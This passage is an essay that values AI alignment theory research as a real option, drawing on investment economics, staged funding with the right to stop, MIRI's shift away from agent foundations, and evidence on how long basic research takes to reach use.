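# Valuing AI alignment theory as a real option when AI timelines are uncertain

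## The parts of the option: what is bought, when it is used and when it expires

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual research meant to explain or guarantee that advanced AI systems act as intended. Most alignment work instead consists of training a model, testing it, finding out what went wrong and changing the training. Developers can often use the results within months. A theorem about how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor may take many years to reach practice, and by then developers may no longer need it or may have no time left to adopt it. Real-options analysis, which economists developed for business investment, can value such research by treating the money spent on it as the price of the right, but not the obligation, to use a result later.

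Four lines of work show the range of the field. Agent foundations is the study of idealised agents and what it means for such an agent to have goals, make decisions or reason about a world that contains it. The complexity theory of scalable oversight concerns when people or weaker AI systems can correctly reward a stronger one. The main example in *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) research agenda, is debate, a game in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Singular learning theory relates the geometry of a network's training loss (the measure of its errors) to what the network learns. AISI's *Learning Theory* suggests using it to track the phases a network passes through in training. Heuristic arguments are reasoning short of proof, for instance about the probability of a rare failure. Researchers hope to make them precise enough for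 a computer to check.

### Options, financial and real

An option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later action at a known or estimated cost. The textbook case is a call option on a share. The buyer pays a sum now, the premium, for the right to buy the share at a fixed price K, the exercise price, until a set date, the expiry. To exercise the option is to use that right. If the share is worth V at expiry, the option pays

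max(V − K, 0)

because the holder buys when V is above K and otherwise lets the option lapse.

Suppose K is $100 and the share will be worth either $150 or $70 in a year, with equal chances. The holder makes $50 if the share is worth $150 and $0 if it is worth $70, because they can choose not to buy, so the average payoff is $25. Someone obliged to buy at $100 would make $50 or lose $30, an average of $10. If the two possible prices were $190 and $30 instead, the average share price and the obliged buyer's average result would stay the same, but the option would pay $90 or nothing, an average of $45. Uncertainty about the asset makes the option worth more, as long as the uncertainty is resolved before the holder has to choose.

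An option is "real" when it gives access to a project or a physical or intangible asset instead of a financial security. Myers (1976) introduced the term in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, a working paper on why firms borrow less than the tax advantages of debt would suggest. He observed that part of a firm's market value lies in investments it has not yet made and may never make, and he treated each such opportunity as a call option whose exercise price is the later investment. He mentioned research spending as one way a firm might acquire these options, but left the theory of how firms acquire them to others. The standard treatment is Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which bases a general account of investment on the facts that most investment is irreversible and that firms can often wait for better information.

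People also use "option" loosely, for any small bet that might lead somewhere. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, object that an option requires an actual claim on a future opportunity. A researcher who publishes an alignment theorem gives every developer the right to use it, so no single funder holds the claim. Sharing a claim can destroy its value in business, because the first firm to enter a market may leave less for the others. But one developer's use of a safety theorem takes nothing away from the next developer. The option therefore keeps its value to society when everyone shares it, though a private company has less reason to pay the premium.

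### Why net present value misses part of the worth

Net present value is expected benefits minus expected costs, both discounted to today, assuming the plan can't change later. The usual rule is to invest when it is positive. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used a simple example to show how this rule can fail when a firm can postpone investing. A factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent. Building today brings in revenue with a present value of $1,100, so the net present value is $300 and the firm should build under the rule. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the net present value is $386. The option to wait is therefore worth an extra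 $86, even though the firm forgoes the first year's sale.

Waiting is not always better. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sale would matter more than the chance to avoid a bad investment, and the firm should build at once. If the choice were now or never, $300 would be the right figure and the ordinary rule would hold. *Investment Opportunities as Real Options* (Luehrman, 1998) likewise finds that option value and net present value are the same when the firm can no longer defer the decision. Pindyck notes that the less time a firm has to delay, the less the value of waiting should affect its choice. This matters for AI because a funder who expects to need a solution in three years has little time to wait.

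The right to stop, by contrast, raises the expected value of research. In an invented example, an exploratory year costs $2 million and finishing the work costs a further $8 million. The exploratory year has a one-in-four chance of showing that the approach is sound. If it does, the finished result is worth $30 million after the cost of adopting it; otherwise it is worth nothing. A funder who commits to the whole programme spends $10 million for an expected return of $7.5 million, and so loses $2.5 million on average. A funder who can stop after the first year pays $2 million for a one-in-four chance of gaining $22 million, which is the $30 million result less the $8 million needed to finish it. That funder gains $3.5 million on average. The $6 million difference is what the second funder expects to save by not finishing work that turns out to be worthless.

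In both examples, the static calculation compares one fixed plan with doing nothing and leaves out plans that depend on what the investor learns. In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis corrects this by calculating a project's full value as its static net present value plus the value of the options that come with managing it actively. So a programme with a negative static value may still deserve funding, and it may be better to delay funding one with a positive static value.

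### The correspondences

Luehrman matched the features of a company project to those of a call option. The right-hand column below adapts that scheme to alignment theory and is not a published mapping.

| Part of the option | For a share | For alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | Price of the option | Research spending |
| Underlying asset (V) | The share | The value of having a solution, beyond what fallback methods would achieve |
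| Exercise | Buying the share | Building the result into the training or assurance of a real AI system |
| Exercise price (K) | Fixed price of the share | The cost of adopting the result, in engineering, computing power, delay and lost performance |
| Expiry | Date in the contract | The need date: the date by which a solution must be in use to affect the outcome |

Fallback methods are the mainly empirical alignment methods that developers would use if no theoretical result were available. The definition of V includes them because a theorem that only duplicates what testing already achieves adds nothing.

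Each row fits alignment theory less neatly than it fits an option on a share. The buyer of a financial option knows the premium and is certain to receive the option, whereas a funder of theory knows neither the total cost nor whether any result will come. The funder's money therefore buys only a chance of getting an option. The funder also pays in instalments, each of which buys the opportunity to pay the next. Trigeorgis calls this an option on options and gives research and development as a typical case.

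The exercise price, K, is easiest to see in debate. One recent version, prover-estimator debate, comes with a proof that in equilibrium one player, the prover, makes mostly correct claims. According to AISI, the method relies on the other player, the estimator, having more computing power than the prover by a certain factor, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists depends on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. Running that algorithm at the scale of a modern model would be impractical. Several of the open problems on AISI's list aim to lower K, either by removing a factor from the computing power the estimator needs or by finding assumptions under which a fast algorithm would be enough. Further theory can thus raise an option's value without strengthening the guarantee. AISI's agenda for learning theory includes a similar problem, which is to find guarantees for agents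 that can run on frontier-scale hardware, since existing proofs often concern idealised reasoners that no computer could run.

A share option expires on a date set in its contract. Real options often have no set date, and Trigeorgis and Reuer give the example of a business opportunity that lapses when a rival enters unexpectedly. The need date for alignment is not fixed either, because it depends on AI timelines, the probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated level of capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that under the shortest credible timelines, many preparations may not be ready in time. The research must also finish well before the need date, since developers still have to turn a result into working practice.

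Nobody can look up V either, because no share price moves with the value of solving alignment. Luehrman reads option values from a table based on the Black–Scholes formula, the standard formula for pricing share options, which requires the variance of the asset's returns. Trigeorgis uses a "twin security", a traded asset that carries the same risk as the project. When no such asset exists, Pindyck's alternative is to calculate the net present value of each available strategy and pick the best. This requires subjective probabilities in place of market data, and the answer is no more reliable than those probabilities.

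### The right to stop and the value of waiting

A funder who has not yet spent anything already holds an option to begin. Spending uses up that option, because researchers' time can't be recovered once it is paid for. In exchange, the funder gets a chance at a second option, which is to use a result. Whether this is a good trade depends largely on where the missing information will come from.

Some things can be learned only by doing the work, such as whether a proof strategy succeeds. In a later paper, *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck called this technical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the time, effort and materials a project will take, which resolves only as the investment proceeds. It favours an early start, because the funder can make a small first payment to learn whether the larger ones are worth making, and stop if they are not.

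Other information arrives whether or not anyone invests. Pindyck's example is input-cost uncertainty, which concerns the price and quantity of labour and materials. For alignment theory, the price of labour includes the future price of using AI systems to do mathematics. Waiting would also show how well the fallback methods work and how close the need date is. All of this favours delay. Trigeorgis and Reuer add that waiting has value only if the investment is hard to reverse and the future is uncertain. Research spending meets both conditions, but there may not be enough time to wait.

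The funder must also be free to use its right to stop. Trigeorgis and Reuer point out that regulation, competitors' moves or earlier contracts can compel a firm to make the next investment, in which case it holds no option. A research institute with permanent staff, doctoral students halfway through their degrees and a public commitment to one agenda may be in that position. In the invented programme above, a funder who could not stop after a bad first year would again face an average loss of $2.5 million.

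### How far the idea has reached alignment theory

As of December 2026, no published work appears to fully value alignment theory as a real option by combining the research cost, the adoption cost and the uncertain date when the theory will be needed in a single calculation. The closest formal work concerns other decisions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the launch of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the option, and competing developers choose when to exercise it. The probability that the system is aligned rises with the time spent on safety research, with diminishing returns, and is almost zero if a developer launches immediately. The model uses a single learning rate for all safety research, so it cannot distinguish a ten-year theory programme from ten weeks of testing. It is also less of an options model than it appears, because its equilibrium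 thresholds follow from the strategic payoffs and not from the random process that represents technological uncertainty.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the model, halving the share for capability research delays completion by 4.1 months, on a reference path of 18 months. This implies that a developer can move the need date, and so the option's expiry, somewhat if it is willing to slow its capability research. Two less closely related papers apply real-options reasoning to companies. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies adopting AI, and *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (2023) uses the reasoning to justify company spending on ethics but does not value theory.

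Informal versions of the argument are easier to find. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) grants that research on future problems may produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harms are severe. For some other risks it favours waiting, because it expects faster safety research to leave time to respond. It does not calculate when the case for waiting should outweigh the case for acting early. Funders reason similarly about small grants. *Why I funded PIBBSS* defends giving $25,000 to an organisation that supports basic research because some of the work, though unlikely to pay off, might be critical if alignment proves harder than expected or AGI arrives later. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for working on theory even if people could not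 finish it in time, because AI systems might continue the work.

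## Paying for research in stages, with the right to stop

Unlike the invented programme above, research rarely gives its funder a clear verdict after one year. The work usually turns out somewhat easier or harder than expected from month to month, and the estimate of how much remains changes accordingly. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* models projects of this kind, which yield nothing until they are complete.

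### A cost that only the work reveals

In the model, a firm works towards an asset of known value V, which it receives on completion. Pindyck writes K for the expected cost of the remaining work (not for an exercise price, as in the table above). When the only uncertainty is technical, K changes over a short interval by

dK = −I dt + β√(IK) dz

I is the rate of spending and dt is the length of the interval, so the first term means that each dollar spent reduces the expected remaining cost by a dollar. The second term adds random shocks to that cost, where dz has an average of zero and a variance of dt, and the constant β sets the size of the shocks. A bad enough shock outweighs the progress, so K can rise even while the firm is spending. The shocks shrink as K nears zero, and the firm learns the total cost only when it finishes.

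The best policy is to invest at full speed while K is below a critical value, K*, and to stop if K rises above it. When the interest rate is zero,

K* = (1 + ½β²)V

Without uncertainty, β is zero and the firm should accept any expected cost up to V, which is the net present value rule. With uncertainty, it should start some projects whose expected cost exceeds V, because it can abandon any that turn out too expensive. In Pindyck's model, the variance of the total cost is β²K²/(2 − β²). A standard deviation of half the expected cost therefore gives a β of about 0.63 and a K* of 1.2V, while one equal to the expected cost gives a β of 1 and a K* of 1.5V. Pindyck thinks β could easily exceed 1 in research and development.

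In these two formulas, β² approaches 2 and K* approaches 2V as the standard deviation grows. If cost estimates drift in this way, the right to stop can therefore justify starting a theory programme whose expected cost is nearly twice the value of its result, but no more.

The limit disappears if a single stage can settle the matter, as in Pindyck's own example. The first stage costs $1 and has an even chance of completing the project. If it doesn't, the firm needs a second stage, which costs $4. The finished project pays $2.8. The expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = $3, so the net present value is −$0.2 and the ordinary rule rejects the project. But a firm that has paid for an unsuccessful first stage would not then spend $4 to get $2.8. It would stop, and so its plan is worth

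−1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = $0.4

The right to stop adds $0.6 because it gives the firm an even chance of avoiding a $1.2 loss. The plan would be worth $0.4 even if the second stage could cost $4,000, since the firm would stop rather than pay that much. So a cheap test that can show an approach is hopeless is worth buying, however much the approach would have cost.

The firm gains nothing by waiting in this example. If it does nothing, I is zero, both terms of the equation vanish, and K stays where it is. A year later the firm faces the same gamble, and at an interest rate of 10 percent the $0.4 is worth only $0.36 today. In the purely technical version of the model, a project that isn't worth starting now never will be. (A price of labour that may fall on its own favours waiting.) Pindyck adds the complication that a firm can sometimes commission an engineering study before it decides whether to build.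 The equivalent for theory might be a few weeks spent looking for a counterexample.

### Starting what one would not promise to finish

Pindyck's basic model treats the payoff as known. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, had earlier examined the case in which the work gradually reveals the benefit. At any point the funder expects a further cost of C and a benefit of μ, and the benefit has a standard deviation of σ. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution, that σ falls in proportion to C as the work proceeds, and that the funder can stop at any moment. The funder should then continue if and only if

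C < E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed variable with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases in which Y is at least μ. For a positive μ and a very small σ, that average is close to μ, and the rule merely requires the benefit to exceed the cost. The average grows with σ. Once σ is more than about 1.25 times C, it can pay to begin even when μ is below zero, meaning that a project forced through to completion would do harm on average even if the research were free.

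Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied this rule in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, which asked whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. They considered a $10 billion programme that would reduce the standard deviation of the eventual cost per barrel by $10 and could lead after ten years to an industry producing a million barrels a day. With the right to stop, the programme was worth starting as long as the government expected coal liquids to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. Without that right, it was worth starting only if the government expected them to be at least $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil. Weitzman and colleagues also suspected that three or four points at which to stop would be nearly as good as continuous review. If they were right, a funder of alignment theory would not need to supervise the research week by week.

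In the synfuels model, the decision depends only on the uncertainty that the programme itself removes. Much of the uncertainty about the value of an alignment theorem comes from questions that theorists can't resolve, including whether fallback methods will be good enough and when the need date will come. Someone who is very unsure about the danger from advanced AI therefore can't use all of that uncertainty as σ, only the part that mathematical work would resolve, which may be small.

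### How much of the value comes from stopping

*Patents and R&D as Real Options* (Schwartz 2003) simulates a drug project with uncertain cost, uncertain income and a risk of outright failure. The project's expected cost is $100 million, of which the company can spend at most $10 million a year, and the cost follows Pindyck's equation. The drug would earn an income that starts at $20 million a year and fluctuates, and most of it ends when the patent expires in year 20. During development, the project can also fail because of events such as a rival winning the patent or a terrible side effect. These failures occur at a rate of 0.07 a year, which ends about half of all projects over ten years. The simulation generates 100,000 possible histories and calculates, at the end of each quarter, whether the company would do better to continue or to abandon the project for good.

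Across the same histories, the project was worth $13.4 million with the right to abandon it and $5.2 million without, so that right accounted for about $8.2 million, or roughly three fifths of the value. The company abandoned the project in 41 percent of the histories, most often in the first two years. A calculation that fixed every quantity at its expected value put the project at −$7.4 million, which would have led to its rejection.

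The right to stop accounts for $8.2 million of the gap between −$7.4 million and $13.4 million. The other $12.6 million was there without any abandonment, because a saving on development adds more to the project's value than an equally large overrun takes away. Schwartz also found that greater uncertainty about cost made the company abandon less often, since there was more to learn by carrying on, whereas greater uncertainty about income made it abandon more often. The right to stop was worth most when the project was marginal.

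The general lesson probably applies to alignment theory, since many lines of it are marginal by any ordinary calculation. The three-fifths figure does not, because Schwartz could estimate costs from earlier drugs and the volatility of income from the prices of traded call options on nine pharmaceutical companies, and no comparable record exists for alignment theorems. The figure also assumes that the company abandons a project as soon as the calculations favor stopping.

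### What a first stage of theory could show

A first stage is useful to a funder only if some possible result would change the next payment. The table gives invented examples for the four lines of work described earlier.

| Line of work | First-stage question | Result that would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory of debate | Is there a fast algorithm for the estimator, at least on a restricted class of problems? | A proof that none exists under any assumption a developer could meet |
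| Singular learning theory | When researchers plant a known change in a small network, do the theory's measurements reveal it before ordinary tests do? | The measurements miss the change or reveal it no sooner |
| Heuristic arguments | In a network small enough to test exhaustively, does the method estimate the rate of a rare failure better than random sampling with the same computing power? | Sampling does as well, and its disadvantage does not grow with the size of the network |
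| Agent foundations | Does a new definition of an agent handle cases that earlier definitions got wrong? | Hard to say, since someone may always find a better definition |

Even a favourable result in a small network might not hold in a large one, so the first stage usually leaves the funder with a revised probability of success. In the programme of the previous section, finishing costs $8 million and a finished result is worth $30 million. After the exploratory year, continuing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above 8/30, or about 27 percent.

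That threshold falls as the work advances. Once only $2 million of spending remains, a 7 percent chance is enough, because the funder can't recover the earlier money by stopping. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, discusses this kind of rational escalation after sunk costs. The reasoning is correct if the remaining work really will need only $2 million, but the same reasoning could justify another year of funding, every year, for a programme that is always one year from a result.

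### Why the right to stop may go unused

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that this is normal in open-ended research. A company developing a technology changes the technology as it works, whereas the holder of a share option can't improve the share. If the technology misses a target, the company has learned only that a certain team failed with a certain amount of time and money, not that another year or another approach would fail too. Adner and Levinthal call this the impossibility of proving failure. The work also reveals possibilities that weren't part of the original case for funding it, and each becomes a reason to continue.

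Executives and project managers also see a project differently. Adner and Levinthal describe executives as "holding the option" and the managers of a single project as "being the option". Ending one project matters little to an executive who has twenty, but its manager knows less about the alternatives and may lose a career if it stops. Managers at one high-technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but kept reprieving.

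*Retrospective Insights from Real Options in R&D* (Lint, 2002) follows one such case to its end. In the early 1990s the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens considered research into a coal-based way of making iron. The research had a negative net present value, but an option valuation based on the volatility of energy prices supported a pilot plant. The valuation assumed a fixed date on which the company would either convert its works or drop the idea. Hoogovens kept its old coking plants in good condition and had no need to replace them, so that date never came, and the company neither exercised the option nor let it lapse. Meanwhile the researchers moved to a different furnace design and joined forces with an American team, so the project was no longer the one the company had valued.

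Pindyck's example can be extended to account for the objection. After an unsuccessful first stage, continuing costs $4 and brings in $2.8, a loss of $1.2. If the firm will stop at that point with probability q, the plan is worth 0.4 − 0.5 × (1 − q) × 1.2, which is positive only if q is above one third. A firm that would continue failed projects more than two-thirds of the time should therefore use the net present value rule and reject the plan.

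The objection applies less to mathematics, because mathematicians can prove that something is impossible. A proof that no fast estimator exists would be a better failure signal than any product developer gets. But such a proof holds only under its assumptions, and AISI already lists the search for better assumptions among its open problems. After a negative theorem, researchers would probably return to that search before giving up, and that might be the right response. The objection applies almost in full to conceptual work on agency, which usually has no conjecture precise enough to refute.

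Funders can also stop too soon. Pindyck cites a model by MacKie-Mason in which investors pay for a project and managers decide whether to continue it. The two groups have different interests and information, and their unequal knowledge of the cost leads them to abandon too many projects. Few funders of alignment theory can judge a proof strategy for themselves, so stopping too soon is probably as real a danger for theory as the death row.

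### MIRI's turn away from alignment research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, is the best-documented case of an organisation giving up alignment theory. From 2013 its main work was agent foundations. In 2017 it added a more engineering-heavy and mostly unpublished programme to find new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

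In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the 2017 project had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the project. One reason he gave for giving up was that progress was too slow relative to when he expected artificial general intelligence to arrive. He argued that if work goes slowly enough under a deadline, it is better to switch to something that might finish in time.

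Most of this fits the problem Adner and Levinthal describe. Three years of work had produced neither proof of failure nor an agreed diagnosis, and some people still wanted to rescue the project. Yet MIRI did stop, at least in that its leaders ended their own work on it. They were senior researchers on the project as well as its managers, so they chose to stop even though it meant giving up their own research.

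Agent foundations research lasted longer. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough, and it had found policymakers and the public more receptive to its warnings than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

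That June, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. It praised the team's work but said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such research producing significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding, but decided against both. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that dealing with the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

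MIRI stopped in 2024 because it expected the option to expire sooner and because it had found what it considered a better use for its money and attention, not because a theorem had failed. These are good reasons for an option holder to stop, but they came from outside the research, and a funder could have reached the same conclusion without paying for the first stage. Stopping also didn't save MIRI much money. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, similar to recent years, and by then, according to MIRI (2025), it had a communications team and a governance team and supported only a small amount of in-house alignment research. The right to stop was therefore worth the value of the policy work minus the value of the research it displaced, a difference nobody can yet measure.

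Some defenders of mathematical safety research think it is too early to abandon the work because of short timelines. They grant that agent foundations is unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, but note that timelines are uncertain and that regulation might lengthen them. Even if existing methods can align the first human-level systems, the defenders doubt that these methods will control much more capable ones, so the theory may be needed later than its critics assume. They add that much empirical safety work investigates problems that foundational research identified years earlier. Moving resources to empirical work would also gain less than it seems to, since that work is not short of money and a good mathematician may not be a good machine-learning engineer.

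The argument about regulation is especially strong against MIRI, which wants governments to halt AI development. A halt would leave more time to use a theory and so raise its value. MIRI partly conceded this when it wrote that it doubted alignment research would succeed unless policy bought the field more time. When a reader of the June announcement asked why an organisation seeking a pause would not also fund work to do during it, a staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. The disagreement is therefore partly about the research itself, and more time would not resolve it.

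The defence lacks any account of when to stop. Its arguments about uncertain timelines and later systems would apply equally well after another ten years without a result. They make a reasonable case for keeping the option open at a modest cost, and the individual researchers who left MIRI with their agendas may be doing roughly that. But a funder can't use these arguments to decide which of those researchers to stop paying.

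### Stopping rules fixed in advance

As a remedy, Adner and Levinthal consider limiting a project from the outset with milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow scope. A funder of theory research could derive a deadline from its own beliefs. Suppose a year of research costs $2 million and a finished result is worth $30 million. If the approach is sound, each year has a one-in-five chance of producing the result. If it is unsound, no amount of work will produce it. Let p be the probability that the approach is sound. Ignoring discounting, another year is worth paying for when 0.2 × p × 30 is more than 2, which means p must be above one third. Every year without a result lowers p. A funder who started with p at 50 percent should stop after four failed years, while a researcher who started at 90 percent and updated just as honestly would go on for thirteen.

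Much of the disagreement between funders, who hold the option, and researchers, whose work is the option, may be of this kind, with no bad faith on either side. If they agree on a date at the start, they argue about p before anyone's job depends on it. The date also gives the funder a sign of failure when the research provides none, since it is easy to see that four years have passed. If the work is published or reviewed by an outside referee, others can also check whether a milestone has been met, which was impossible for most of MIRI's 2017 programme.

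When a deadline passes without a result, the funder still can't tell whether the problem is hard or impossible. In the example, a sound approach has a 41 percent chance of producing no result in four years, in which case the funder will drop good work. Milestones can also distort the research, because a team that must prove a theorem by June will look for one it can prove in time. A rule about mathematical progress also doesn't cover the events that led MIRI to change course in 2024. To cover them, the funder would have to include the need date in the rule as well, for instance by reviewing the programme whenever the funder's median forecast of the time left before that date falls below the time the work still requires.

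Adner and Levinthal worried most that stopping a project would lose the discoveries made on the way to a missed target. Commentators treated the difficulty of stopping as a problem for better management to solve, but Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that efficient abandonment involves a strategic trade-off. The trade-off is likely to be severe in conceptual research, where the main product of a failed attempt may be a better question. A funder could let a stopped team apply again with the new question, in competition with other uses of the money. But then every team nearing its deadline would have a reason to find a new question.

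## The ordinary case: slow-maturing basic science without a deadline

MIRI gave up agent foundations largely because it expected to run out of time. Most funders of basic science never have to judge whether that will happen. If a result about enzymes takes ten years longer than they hoped, people start to benefit ten years later, and the funders count only that delay as a loss. It helps to value research without a deadline before asking how a deadline changes the value of alignment theory.

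### How long research takes to reach use

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed research executives at 76 large American firms in seven industries about the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives judged that, without academic research from the previous 15 years, about 11 percent of the products and 9 percent of the processes would have come at least a year later or not at all. For these innovations, an average of seven years passed between the academic finding and the first commercial use. Industry averages ranged from 4.2 years for instruments to 9.8 for metals.

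Those seven years cover only the last part of the maturity lag, which runs from the start of a line of research to the use of its result. Mansfield measured from the last finding the product needed, so he left out the years spent reaching that finding and any older science behind it. He also excluded research more than 15 years old, which ruled out very long lags. That limit may matter less than it seems, since he cites an earlier study by Gellman that had no such limit and found an average of 7.2 years. But both averages cover only research that reached a product, because the lag can't be measured for research that hasn't yet been used.

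Mansfield (1998) updated *Academic research and industrial innovation* by repeating the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994, and found very similar results overall. But the lag had become significantly shorter, according to AcaWiki's summary of the update.

Ideas also take time to spread within science. Adams and Clemmons (2013), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, measured the gap between scientific papers and the earlier papers they cite, and found that it averaged six years between 1981 and 1999. The gap was longer for complex papers and older lines of research, and shorter for larger teams. If a theorem has to pass through two or three further papers before an engineer can use it, the process might therefore take well over a decade. This estimate is rough because the average includes citations made long after the first researchers picked up an idea.

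Other economists look for the effect of research in productivity statistics. Adams (1990), in *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth*, did so for the United States from 1949 to 1983. His general method, described in *The Contribution of Science and Technology to Production* (Adams 2005), treats the accumulated stock of past research as an input to production, alongside labour and capital. It is hard to decide how old research must be before it affects output. *Research Lags Revisited*, a paper on American agriculture, argues that many researchers assume too short a lag, and that research keeps affecting production for a long time.

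Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, used changes in government research funding to estimate how long such funding takes to affect productivity. A simple comparison of spending and productivity could mislead, because governments may raise research budgets for reasons that also affect innovation. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore reviewed all the significant postwar changes in research funding at five federal agencies for those that were largely unexpected and free of such influences. After an increase in nondefence funding, business productivity rose gradually, and the rise became statistically clear 8 to 15 years later. They found little evidence that defence research produced a lasting gain within 15 years, though its benefits may take longer to appear. The nondefence money also paid for applied research and development, much of it at NASA, so the lag for basic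 research alone could be longer.

Individual cases vary widely around these averages. A panel of Nobel and Kavli prize winners said the time from basic research to application ranges from six months to 50 years (Joanna Roberts, 2019, *Basic research to world-changing applications can take 6 months*). One of them, the chemist Ben Feringa, traced the smartphone to work on transistors and display materials in the 1940s and 1950s.

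### What a lag costs

Suppose a result will be worth V on the day it is ready and will stay useful from then on. If it is ready after a lag of L years, and the discount rate is r, it is worth

V · e^(−rL)

today, before the funder counts the cost and the chance of success. With r at 3 percent and L at 10 years, this is 0.74V. The table shows the fraction of V that remains for other lags and rates.

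| Lag | r = 1% | r = 3% | r = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 10 years | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 50 years | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

At a 3 percent discount rate, each extra year of delay removes about 3 percent of the remaining value. For example, if the result brings the same benefit every year forever, V is about 33 times the annual benefit, and a year's delay loses one year's benefit, or about 3 percent of V.

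The discount rate can matter as much as the lag. Mansfield ignored older research partly because distant benefits count for so little at high discount rates. He pointed out that at 20 percent, a dollar received in 20 years is worth about 3 cents now. At 3 percent, it is worth 55 cents.

In this formula, uncertainty about the lag slightly raises a result's expected value. A result that is equally likely to take 5 years or 15 is worth 0.749V on average, compared with 0.741V if it is certain to take 10. The gain from arriving five years early is a little larger than the loss from arriving five years late.

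Mansfield's estimate of the return on academic research shows how much delay an ordinary programme can have and still be worth funding. He assumed that benefits begin seven years after the research and last for eight years, because by then someone else would have made the same discoveries. (The firms he surveyed thought they would have had to wait at least nine.) On these assumptions, academic research returned 28 percent a year to society. If the same benefits begin after 14 years instead, his formula gives a return of about 15 percent, though he did not make this calculation himself. Doubling the delay nearly halves the return, but the research would still be a good investment for anyone who discounts at 3 percent.

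Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate much higher returns, between 140 and 210 percent for nondefence research. They derived this range from the relation between the stock of government research and national productivity, whereas Mansfield added up dated benefits from a limited set of innovations and chose low figures wherever he was unsure. The two estimates are therefore not directly comparable. Both suggest that slow public research has earned high returns on average, but they are weaker evidence about any single programme.

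### Public research as a chain of options

The formula treats a result as if it went straight into use. Basic research more often makes an applied project possible, which may then make a product possible, and at each step someone can decide to stop. Vonortas and Desai (2007), in *'Real options' framework to assess public research investments*, proposed analysing public research strategies as such chains of real options. They wanted to combine strategic planning and budgeting, which research organisations had largely kept apart, and argued that the method could in principle also cover long-term basic research.

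Valuing a chain starts with the last stage and works back. In an invented example, five years of basic research cost $1 million and have a one-in-ten chance of making an applied project possible. That project costs $10 million, also takes five years and has a one-in-three chance of leading to a product. The product costs $50 million to develop and is then worth $200 million, so the right to develop it is worth $150 million. Each stage's cost is paid at its start, and the discount rate is 3 percent.

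At the start of the applied stage, a one-in-three chance of $150 million in five years' time is worth $43 million. Subtracting the stage's $10 million cost leaves $33 million. Five years earlier, at the start of the basic research, a one-in-ten chance of that $33 million is worth $2.8 million. Subtracting the $1 million cost of the basic research leaves $1.8 million. If each stage took ten years instead of five, the basic research would still be worth $1.0 million after its cost. The longer lag reduces the present value of the payoff, but it also postpones the $10 million cost, which has only a one-in-ten chance of being incurred.

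Suppose a second industry finds a use for the same basic result, with the same costs and chances. The later stages of that use add another $2.8 million to the value of the original research, while the cost of that research stays the same. A company that can't sell to the second industry would leave this gain out of its calculation, but a government should include it. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, notes that scientific knowledge is generally regarded as a strong public good, so funding it is largely the government's responsibility.

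Basic research is hard to value in practice because funders rarely know what it will lead to. Someone valuing transistor research in 1950 could not have foreseen the smartphone. Counting only foreseeable uses will tend to undervalue basic research, but a generous allowance for unforeseen uses could justify funding almost any project.

### When the people who need a result cannot pay

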